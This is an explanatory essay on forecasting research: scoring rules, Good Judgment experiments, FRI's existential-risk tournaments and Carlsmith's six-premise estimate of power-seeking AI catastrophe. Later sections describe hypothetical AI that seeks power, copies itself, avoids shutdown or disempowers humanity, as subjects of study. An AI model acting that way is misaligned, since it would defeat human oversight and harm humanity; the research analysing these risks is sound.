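The researchers replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category. With two categories, roughly what phrases like "we judge that" convey, a forecast of 90% becomes 75%. With three (low, moderate and high confidence), it becomes about 83%. They also tried seven equal categories, and the seven that the US Director of National Intelligence recommends, which include narrow bands for probabilities of 5% or less and 95% or more. The table gives the average increase in the Brier score on the 0–1 scale.

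| | Score before rounding | Seven official categories | Seven equal categories | Three | Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' percentage increases are so large partly because their scores on many questions were close to zero. If someone gives a 2% chance to an event that doesn't happen, the score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 25% raises the score to 0.0625, which is about 156 times as high. The median increase for superforecasters was 142% with two categories and only 1.7% with the official seven.

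Rounding forecasts to the seven official categories made the average forecaster's score only slightly worse, moving it from 0.153 to about 0.154. This result assumes that readers take each phrase to mean the midpoint of its category, but Sherman Kent's colleagues could not agree on whether "a serious possibility" meant more or less than 50%. Friedman and colleagues did not ask anyone to forecast in words, so they measured the information lost in rounding but not the further loss from misreading.

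Rounding forecasts to seven equal categories reduced superforecasters' accuracy most at the extremes. It raised their error scores by 86% on average for probabilities below about 14%, but by only 2% for those near 50%. Other forecasters did not show the same skill with small probabilities. When the researchers rounded everyone's forecasts in the lowest category, the average score got 3.4% worse but the median got slightly better. Under a scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, rounding these forecasts improved the average too.

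Tournament data are strong evidence that some people can tell a 2% risk from a 7% risk, but those people had proved their skill on many earlier questions. When someone without such a record puts the risk of a rare disaster at 2%, the estimate may be no more informative than "very unlikely".

Friedman and colleagues found that forecasters gained more from precision if they had training, worked in groups or answered more questions. More education or better numeracy did not increase the gain once the researchers controlled for overall accuracy. The effect of answering more questions is partly statistical, because small losses from imprecision are easier to detect in people who make many forecasts. The forecasts were made an average of 76 days before the question closed, so the study can't show whether precision helps over several years.

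### Do people score well by waiting?

Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, question whether the tournament's scores measure foresight at all. The usual Brier score averages a person's errors from the day of their first forecast, so people can improve their scores by waiting for news. Suppose a question stays open for ten days and the event happens. Ann says 60% for eight days and 90% for the last two, and scores 0.13. Bob waits until the ninth day, says 90%, and scores 0.01. Lower scores are better, so Bob beats Ann even though his forecasts were never more accurate than hers.

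Schuler and colleagues proposed scores that account for when people forecast and penalize errors more as a question nears its end, when it should be easier to answer. They applied these scores to 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions from the four-year tournament. Superforecasters still did well, but the researchers concluded that training and teamwork "may not improve foresight" as they define it.

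Mellers and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. Training and teamwork still predicted better scores after they controlled for the timing of people's first forecasts and how often they updated them. Teams also had an advantage in the first week of a question, before anyone could have gained much by waiting. The new score is also debatable, since a government may value an early warning more than an accurate forecast the day before an event. Still, the result weakens the claim that an hour's training makes people better at foreseeing events. The superforecasters' skill now looks better established than the methods for teaching it.

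### More moderate opinions

Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes tested whether forecasting has benefits besides accuracy. They recruited people for a tournament on US politics and randomly assigned some to a control group that made no forecasts. One question was whether President Trump would announce a US withdrawal from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, in his first 100 days. Harford (2018), in *Why good forecasters become better people*, reports that by the end the forecasters held more moderate views on various policies and were less inclined to see the other side as extremists. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the project, gives the same summary.

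The researchers had predicted this effect, expecting people to become more moderate as they thought critically about their own beliefs, according to the abstract that Marginal Revolution reproduced in *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018). Harford compares this to asking people how a flush toilet works. Most find they can't explain it, and people who try to explain a policy such as the Affordable Care Act also tend to become humbler and more moderate.

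It is not clear that the change was an improvement, though it looks like a pure process benefit. Harford points out that centrism isn't always a virtue, and a person who moves towards the middle can move away from the truth. The control group neither estimated probabilities nor received scores, so the experiment can't show which of the two changed people's minds. The change also took months of forecasting, and few people asked for a single estimate of a risk will ever do that much.

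### What good forecasters write

Forecasters in the tournaments also explained their answers. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) used software to compare the first explanations that good and bad forecasters gave on each question.

One IARPA question asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. Another began to work out a base rate by noting that the last known launch of this kind had been in 2017. Karvetski and colleagues trained a program to recognise such comparisons with past events from words like "last", "average" and "highest". They used another program to score how far a writer grappled with opposing views rather than piling up reasons for one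 side.

The best forecasters made more comparisons with past events, wrote more about the past and engaged more with opposing views. Training and teamwork improved accuracy and also made people's explanations more like those of superforecasters.

These results fit the idea that better reasoning produces better forecasts. They are more encouraging than the trials of ACH, in which analysts documented their reasoning better without becoming more accurate. But the link between style and accuracy is a correlation, and it may exist because knowledgeable people have more past cases to mention. If so, teaching others to mention past cases would do little to improve their forecasts.

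### Rewarding the reasoning or the result

The Good Judgment Project tested this more directly in 2014–15, with 1,850 forecasters and 137 questions. Everyone in the main experiment first had the same 90-minute training. The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of three kinds of accountability: scores for accuracy only, for process only, or for both. Half of the process score depended on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and linking to sources. The other half depended on how useful other forecasters found the person's explanations.

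| What the researchers scored | Brier score of the group's average forecast (0–1 scale) | Readers who changed their forecast after seeing an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.140 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.150 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.165 | 10.6% |

Forecasters judged on accuracy made the best forecasts, and their lead over those judged on process grew during the year. The process group made the least accurate forecasts but wrote the most persuasive explanations. When readers changed their forecasts, they moved in the right direction 85% of the time. They gained about as much from one group's explanations as from another's, so the process group's explanations helped readers despite the group's lower accuracy.

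In all three groups, people who said they applied the training more often were more accurate. Even so, following good practice for the sake of a process score was less effective than pursuing accuracy directly. The researchers suggest that scoring people on process encourages them to follow the rules, while scoring them on accuracy encourages them to experiment and notice what works. They tried only one way of scoring process, and a better one might have been as effective. The difference for individuals was also small, about 0.009 on the 0–1 scale.

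Scoring does not help on every kind of task. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, reports that holding people accountable generally failed to improve their judgment on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse.

### Why scores may discipline thinking

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) presents tournaments as a way to improve public debate, because everyone answers the same questions under the same rules. A commentator who warns that tariffs "could" start a trade war can claim to have been right whatever happens, but a forecaster who gives 80% to a defined event by a fixed date can't reinterpret the forecast afterwards and will score worse for exaggerating. Over dozens of questions, the scores also show which habits work. In the accountability experiment, people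 judged on accuracy received new scores about three times a month.

On this account, much of the benefit comes from expecting to be scored, and estimating a probability mainly makes the scoring possible. The accountability experiment supports this view because all three groups gave probabilities and wrote explanations but differed in what the researchers scored.

Organisers also have to score forecasters on many questions to tell the skilled from the lucky. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this leaves little time to think about each question, and notes that some forecasters spent longer preparing a talk than on a typical tournament question. One remedy is to reward explanations separately. In *Forecasting Best Practices*, RAND interviews the winners of a tournament that did this. One had the best accuracy, and another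 wrote the best explanation in the final month.

### Questions that take decades

None of this carries over easily to questions that will stay open for decades. Someone who makes a 25-year forecast at 40 will learn the result at 65, too late to correct the habits behind it. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not on every topic. The study shows that long-range forecasts can still contain real knowledge, at least about things that change slowly.

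Until a forecast of human extinction from AI can be scored, other people can judge it only by the reasoning behind it. That puts forecasters of AI risk in much the same position as the process group, whose members wrote the most persuasive explanations but made the least accurate forecasts. Like good forecasters in general, AI forecasters can still state exactly what they are predicting, look for comparable past events and take opposing views seriously. They can also forecast nearer events that bear on extinction and be scored on those. But nobody has shown that skill at forecasting a few months ahead carries over to several decades, and the IARPA tournament could not test this because all its questions had to close before it ended.

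## Forecasters and AI experts on the risk of extinction

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to questions about human extinction, because feedback is slow and good early indicators are hard to find. A few months later, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock co-founded, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It rewarded participants for their explanations as well as their forecasts, partly to see whether they could persuade one another.

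In a tournament from June to October 2022, 169 participants forecast threats from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so the two figures are probably swapped. The tournament had four stages. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions online with others of their own type, and then joined mixed groups before forecasting again.

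For questions about the years after 2030, FRI used reciprocal scoring. Forecasters gave their own probability and predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Those whose predictions came closest to the two groups' answers scored best. FRI also awarded prizes for good written explanations.

### An eightfold disagreement

These are the median probabilities that AI will cause a catastrophe or extinction. A catastrophe means AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

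| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. But only 29 AI experts answered that question, and they were not a cross-section of their field. Readers who commented on FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the tournament's experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

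Some of the disagreement about AI may arise because the experts were readier to believe in disasters of any kind, or the superforecasters readier to dismiss them. The superforecasters' median for extinction through nuclear war was 0.074%, and a reader of the announcement quotes the experts' as 0.55%. The experts' figure is seven or eight times as high, as it was for AI, and both groups put the risk from nuclear war at a little under a fifth of the risk from AI. FRI describes AI as the topic on which the groups were furthest apart, but it measures the gap in percentage points. It also found that people who gave high figures for one threat tended to give high figures for the others.

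The groups also had similar priorities. Before and after the tournament, FRI asked how people would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time. The superforecasters put nuclear war first in only one case, after the tournament, when they divided an imaginary $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks. Unlike the two analysts of the company network, the two groups disagreed about the total but would have spent the money in much the same way.

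The absolute estimates may depend heavily on how FRI asked for them. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when FRI asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. Readers of the announcement debated whether the format or the accompanying examples of very unlikely events caused the difference. An FRI employee expected experts and superforecasters to be less susceptible, which is plausible, but even a tenfold distortion would be bigger than the gap between the two groups.

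### Four months of argument

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants exchanged millions of words and few changed their minds. The peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), reports that neither side materially moved the other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues find this puzzling if people were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking to confirm their existing views, with little risk that events would soon embarrass them. In support, they note that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

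The contrast between long and short run is weak evidence of bias, because someone who sincerely thinks the danger begins when AI surpasses humans would also make ordinary forecasts for the next two years. Participants also gave more practical explanations. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast and often waiting more than a week for comments, by which time they had forgotten the details. Their dozen teammates were mostly anonymous. Another wanted video calls and could not remember ever changing their mind in a comment thread.

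Reciprocal scoring seemed to support the lower estimates. Among the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers, the median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people, it was 0.24%. But Hadshar warns that superforecasters were better than the experts at predicting other superforecasters and no better at predicting experts. Superforecasters belong to a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so they may have scored well because they knew one another's opinions.

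The debate did help show what people disagreed about. Teams argued mainly over whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a plausible way to kill everyone. Doubters pointed out that millions of people live in remote places. Others answered that an AI might use engineered diseases and would need to succeed only once.

After the tournament, FRI asked people to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI cheap and capable enough to replace all human labour, had arrived by 2070.

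| Median chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, from AI, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The first row differs from the earlier medians because it covers only people who answered the later survey. The ratio between the groups' medians falls from about nine to six if AGI is assumed to arrive, so different expectations about when it will arrive explain only part of the disagreement. Allowing another century reduces the ratio to little more than two, so the superforecasters evidently thought that any disaster would take longer to unfold. The wording of the questions differed slightly, and medians of different questions cannot be combined precisely, but comparing 0.38% with 3% would not have revealed this pattern.

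### What the first results show

By 2025 FRI knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its report, summarised in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, shows that both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
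| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying the four ratios favours the experts by about 65 to 1, but only if the four results were independent. All four depended on how fast language models improved, so anyone who misjudged that was likely to get all four wrong, and the results should count as closer to one surprise than to four.

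The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters forecast $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but this made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

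Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These formulas do well when most questions concern rare events or slow-moving quantities, as many of these did. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the formula that extended the trend.

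FRI had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range estimates to trust. The correlations between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The scores are therefore not yet a reason to prefer either 0.38% or 3%. The AI questions also covered only what AI could do, and someone who predicts that correctly can still be wrong about whether AI will be dangerous.

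### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 FRI ran a smaller project to find out why people disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 working paper by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it as an adversarial collaboration, or joint research by people on opposite sides of a dispute. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025. Nine of the 11 sceptical participants were superforecasters. The 11 worried participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism.

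Over eight weeks, sceptics and worried participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median estimate | Before | After |
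|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% |

Even the worried experts' five-point drop was partly a response to events outside the debate. Of the six who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun paying to AI risk after the release of the language model GPT-4.

Such disagreements may arise because sceptics don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so familiarity may be a result of concern as much as a cause. In the collaboration, 80 hours of work barely changed the sceptics' views, and Rosenberg and colleagues judged that each group could summarise the other's arguments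 well. However, a reader of FRI's account of the project noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the worried group's first point, that survival requires many things to go right.

The two groups agreed on more than their totals suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried expert gave 88%. Sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the population or a steep fall in well-being. But when FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the sceptics' median answer was 2450 and the worried group's was 2045. The sceptics expected AI to become very capable within the century but to take some 350 years longer to gain that kind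 of power. FRI lists this gap among the things it still can't explain.

The groups also started from different precedents. Sceptics relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

### How much would an answer change someone's mind?

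FRI asked the participants to look for cruxes, or questions whose answers would change their estimates, and preferred ones that would be settled by 2030. A crux is more useful if it would change an estimate a lot and is reasonably likely to do so. Value of information combines the size and likelihood of the change by measuring how far a person expects the answer to move their estimate.

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 2% and thinks some warning event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, she will raise her estimate to 6%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 1%. These figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% = 2%. Her estimate has a 20% chance of rising four percentage points and an 80% chance of falling one, an average absolute change of 1.6 points.

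A movement in points is hard to interpret on its own, so FRI reports a percentage of the maximum. The maximum is what she would learn from an oracle who told her whether AI will in fact cause extinction. The worked figures that Rosenberg and colleagues give fit a standard measure of uncertainty called entropy, which is zero when an outcome is certain and highest when its probability is 50%. For a probability *p*:

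entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

At 2%, the forecaster's entropy is 0.141 bits, and the oracle would remove all of it. The entropy would rise to 0.327 bits if the warning event happened and fall to 0.081 bits if it didn't, for a probability-weighted average of 0.130 bits. The question is therefore expected to remove 0.011 bits, about 8% of the maximum. At least half of the participants in each group had a crux that would remove 5–10% of the maximum or more.

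A question can be informative to both sides without reducing their disagreement. To show what scores of this size mean, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a worried participant and a sceptic who each give some event a 20% chance. These are separate examples, but the table below treats the two events as the same.

| | If the event happens (20%) | If it does not (80%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried participant | 6.2% | 29.7% | 25% |
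| Sceptic | 3.37% | 0.41% | 1% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 2.8 | 29.3 | 24 |

If the event happened, their disagreement would almost end, but the expected gap is still 24 points, the same as today's. Each person's estimates after learning whether the event happened have to average out to their present estimate. As long as the same person would have the higher estimate either way, two people can expect the answer to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely the event is.

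The crux that would narrow the gap most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the worried experts would be reassured if it didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of one sceptic and one worried expert, learning the answer would narrow the gap by about 5% on average, from 22.7 points to 21.5. It is not very surprising that short-term questions explained so little of the disagreement, because experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had often agreed about short-term AI developments.

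Most cruxes mattered to only one side. The worried group cared more about progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Neither group expected to learn much from AI's near-term economic effects or from progress in many of its capabilities, so the experts' better forecasts of AI benchmarks are less relevant to the dispute about extinction than they first appear. Each group did expect to learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds.

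### Finding better questions

Between May 2022 and October 2023, FRI developed another way to look for cruxes. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters, who named events that would substantially change their estimates of the risk of extinction. Interviewees could then name further events that would matter if an earlier one happened, so the result is called a tree. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions.

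Eight superforecasters then gave the probability of each event and said how it would change their estimates. They did the same for ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For questions to be settled between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was 11, but this difference was not statistically significant.

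The highest-scoring question, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual, was worth 6.3% of the maximum. Another, worth 3.6%, was whether AI systems would take away people's basic freedoms on a large scale, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. The best question from the platforms was worth 0.28%, so "nine times as informative" means a rise from almost nothing to a few percent of the maximum.

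With a panel of eight, one person's unusual answers can shift an average considerably. All eight were relatively sceptical about AI risk, and they made some of their forecasts very quickly. The scores also depend on people knowing what would change their minds, which nobody can check until some of the events have happened or failed to happen. The comparison is also a little unfair to the platforms, which choose questions because they are interesting, not because they might be indicators of extinction.

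Finding a crux is a benefit of the process, but the researchers needed probabilities to rank the cruxes. An event with almost no chance of happening by 2030 has a value of information close to zero, even if it would terrify everyone and might seem, in an interview, like the most important thing to watch for.

### Did the debate fail?

Rosenberg and colleagues write that thoughtful people engaged with each other for a long time but "converged very little". They take this as a reason to ask how much beliefs about AI depend on explicit arguments. One could also call the project a success, because it showed where the participants disagreed.

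There is good evidence that the collaboration clarified the disagreement, beyond showing that one group was more worried than the other. Before it, one could reasonably suspect that the superforecasters had not heard the arguments or had not taken them seriously. Afterwards that was much less plausible, and it was clear that the two sides expected similarly capable AI by 2100 but a very different pace of change after that.

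But the researchers explain the remaining disagreement only vaguely, attributing much of it to differences in worldview, such as how far people trust long theoretical arguments. One reader replied that this is a worldview only if the worried group also trusts such arguments on other subjects. Another thought that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory, since the past can't supply the evidence. A third argued that if a long argument fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records, it is probably not good enough. That objection would be strong if skill at short-range forecasting carried over to predicting extinction, but the tournament's results provide no evidence that it does.

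The results of FRI's adversarial collaboration are better evidence that the disagreement about extinction risk is deep than that probabilities are useless for discussing it. FRI chose participants because they disagreed strongly, and it had no comparison group that debated without probabilities. Researchers in other fields often change their minds just as little. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

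The sceptics did not regard their own figures as reassuring. One wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die. People who hold that view can decide whether to act without settling the number, though they might still need it to decide how much to sacrifice.

### Has the work changed any decisions?

In 2026 a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold attacked the whole field in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. The forecaster estimated that funders connected with effective altruism had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and could not show that it had improved decisions, whereas the movement could point to about 200,000 lives saved from malaria. In *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, someone who had worked in the field similarly complained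 that even organisations that champion forecasting seldom change their plans because of it.

Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, replied in a comment on the essay that FRI had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, but that most of the details were confidential. In his clearest public example, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) told FRI that the tournament had played a part in its call for proposals for better tests of AI. Forecasters had expected AI to reach the top scores on most existing tests within a few years. Their answers also suggested that progress on those tests would do little to settle disagreements about AI's impact.

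The forecast's inaccuracy did no harm here because AI improved faster than the forecasters expected, which made new tests more urgent. But the evidence for the decision is second-hand, and the funder might have issued the invitation anyway.

One critic replied that showing influence is not the same as showing improvement. Another argued that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk were wrong and might have made AI companies' safety policies worse. That would be false assurance, but the critic offered no evidence that any company had relaxed a safeguard because of the estimates. Rosenberg answered that FRI's work in this area had mostly concerned biological weapons and cyberattacks, on which experts and superforecasters largely agree. The details are confidential, so outsiders cannot check the benefits he describes or the harm his critics suspect.

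Some defenders of forecasting have a more modest aim. On the essay's LessWrong page, an organiser of yearly AI forecasting surveys said the surveys are meant to show how fast AI is advancing compared with people's expectations and to identify the people who predict it best, not to produce forecasts that directly guide important decisions. Rosenberg, too, conceded that he had been underwhelmed by how well typical experts and superforecasters predicted AI progress.

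### The newer panels

FRI now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions the same people repeatedly over three years. In 2025, *Introducing LEAP* announced the panel, made up of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Unlike a single tournament, repeated questions can show whether people revise their views as AI advances.

An early question showed how easily a survey can go wrong. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked people to predict what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match for what had happened. FRI revised its report after readers pointed out that it had misdescribed the question, which did not ask how likely each scenario was. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also objected that even the slow scenario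 described something close to AGI. Someone who expected less progress than that had no suitable option.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which FRI published in June 2026, reported when the panel expected AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. If superforecasters still think extinction much less likely than experts do, the reason can no longer be that they expect AGI later. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers the panel's next round of questions, returns to the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, both from any source and directly from AI.

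The next large batch of tournament questions will resolve in 2030, along with most of the cruxes from the adversarial collaboration. In one tournament question, superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. McCaslin and colleagues also suggest checking whether forecasters change their estimates of extinction in the way they said they would. For example, a sceptic who said an event would raise their estimate from 1% to 3.37%, but who stayed at 1% after it happened, would have been wrong about what would change their mind.

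## Carlsmith's six-step estimate of AI catastrophe

FRI asked people how likely extinction was and then tried to find out why their answers differed. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, started with the argument instead. He divided the case for an AI catastrophe into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied them. He wrote that he mainly hoped to lay out the argument so that people could debate it productively, rather than to push a specific number. A dozen reviewers and 21 superforecasters later put their own probabilities on the argument.

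### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably well what they could gain from having power over people. Because power helps with almost any goal, an APS system with a goal its makers did not intend might try to take power from them.

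| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of those in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
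| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 40% for premise 5, for example, is the chance that AI disempowers humanity given that it has already done $1 trillion of damage, about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilization. People could survive one, so his total of about 5% is not directly comparable with the tournament's medians for extinction.

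He also explains how each premise could be false. Premise 2 could fail because companies might get what they want from collections of specialised systems that never plan as a single agent. Premise 4 could fail because smaller accidents would probably come first and prompt people to act. A critic of the 5% estimate can therefore identify the particular reason they reject.

The product is very sensitive to small changes in the premises. Someone who put the first five premises ten points higher and was certain of the sixth would get 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50, or 12.7%. Someone who put the first five ten points lower would get 1.8%. Few people could say with confidence whether the premise about incentives to build APS systems should get 80% or 90%, so two people's estimates could differ sevenfold without their being able to explain why they disagree.

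When Carlsmith entered low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Drawing each premise's value at random from a distribution narrowed the range, because separate draws rarely all come out high. But he noted that this method misses some correlations, because a person who has underestimated one premise may have underestimated the others for the same reason. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

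In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He gave no new figures for the premises, so the update lacks the main advantage of his method, and readers cannot tell what changed his mind. Raising either premise 3 or premise 5 from 40% to 80% would double the total to just over 10%. A higher figure for premise 3 would be a reason to work on building safe systems, while a higher figure for premise 5 would be a reason to work on stopping dangerous ones.

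In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he would help Anthropic, a leading AI company, design the character of its model, Claude. His estimate of the risk was still in double digits. The deciding factor for him was the effect he was likely to have there, and someone else with the same estimate might have refused the job.

### Same total, different reasons

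Open Philanthropy asked for reviews of the draft. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains 12 of them, with each reviewer's probabilities. Carlsmith later added the median forecasts of the 21 superforecasters, whom Good Judgment had recruited with Open Philanthropy's funding. The table shows most of these figures as percentages, from the highest total to the lowest.

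| | 1. Possible by 2070 | 2. Incentives | 3. Safety much harder | 4. Costly failures | 5. Loss of power | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
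| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none given | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

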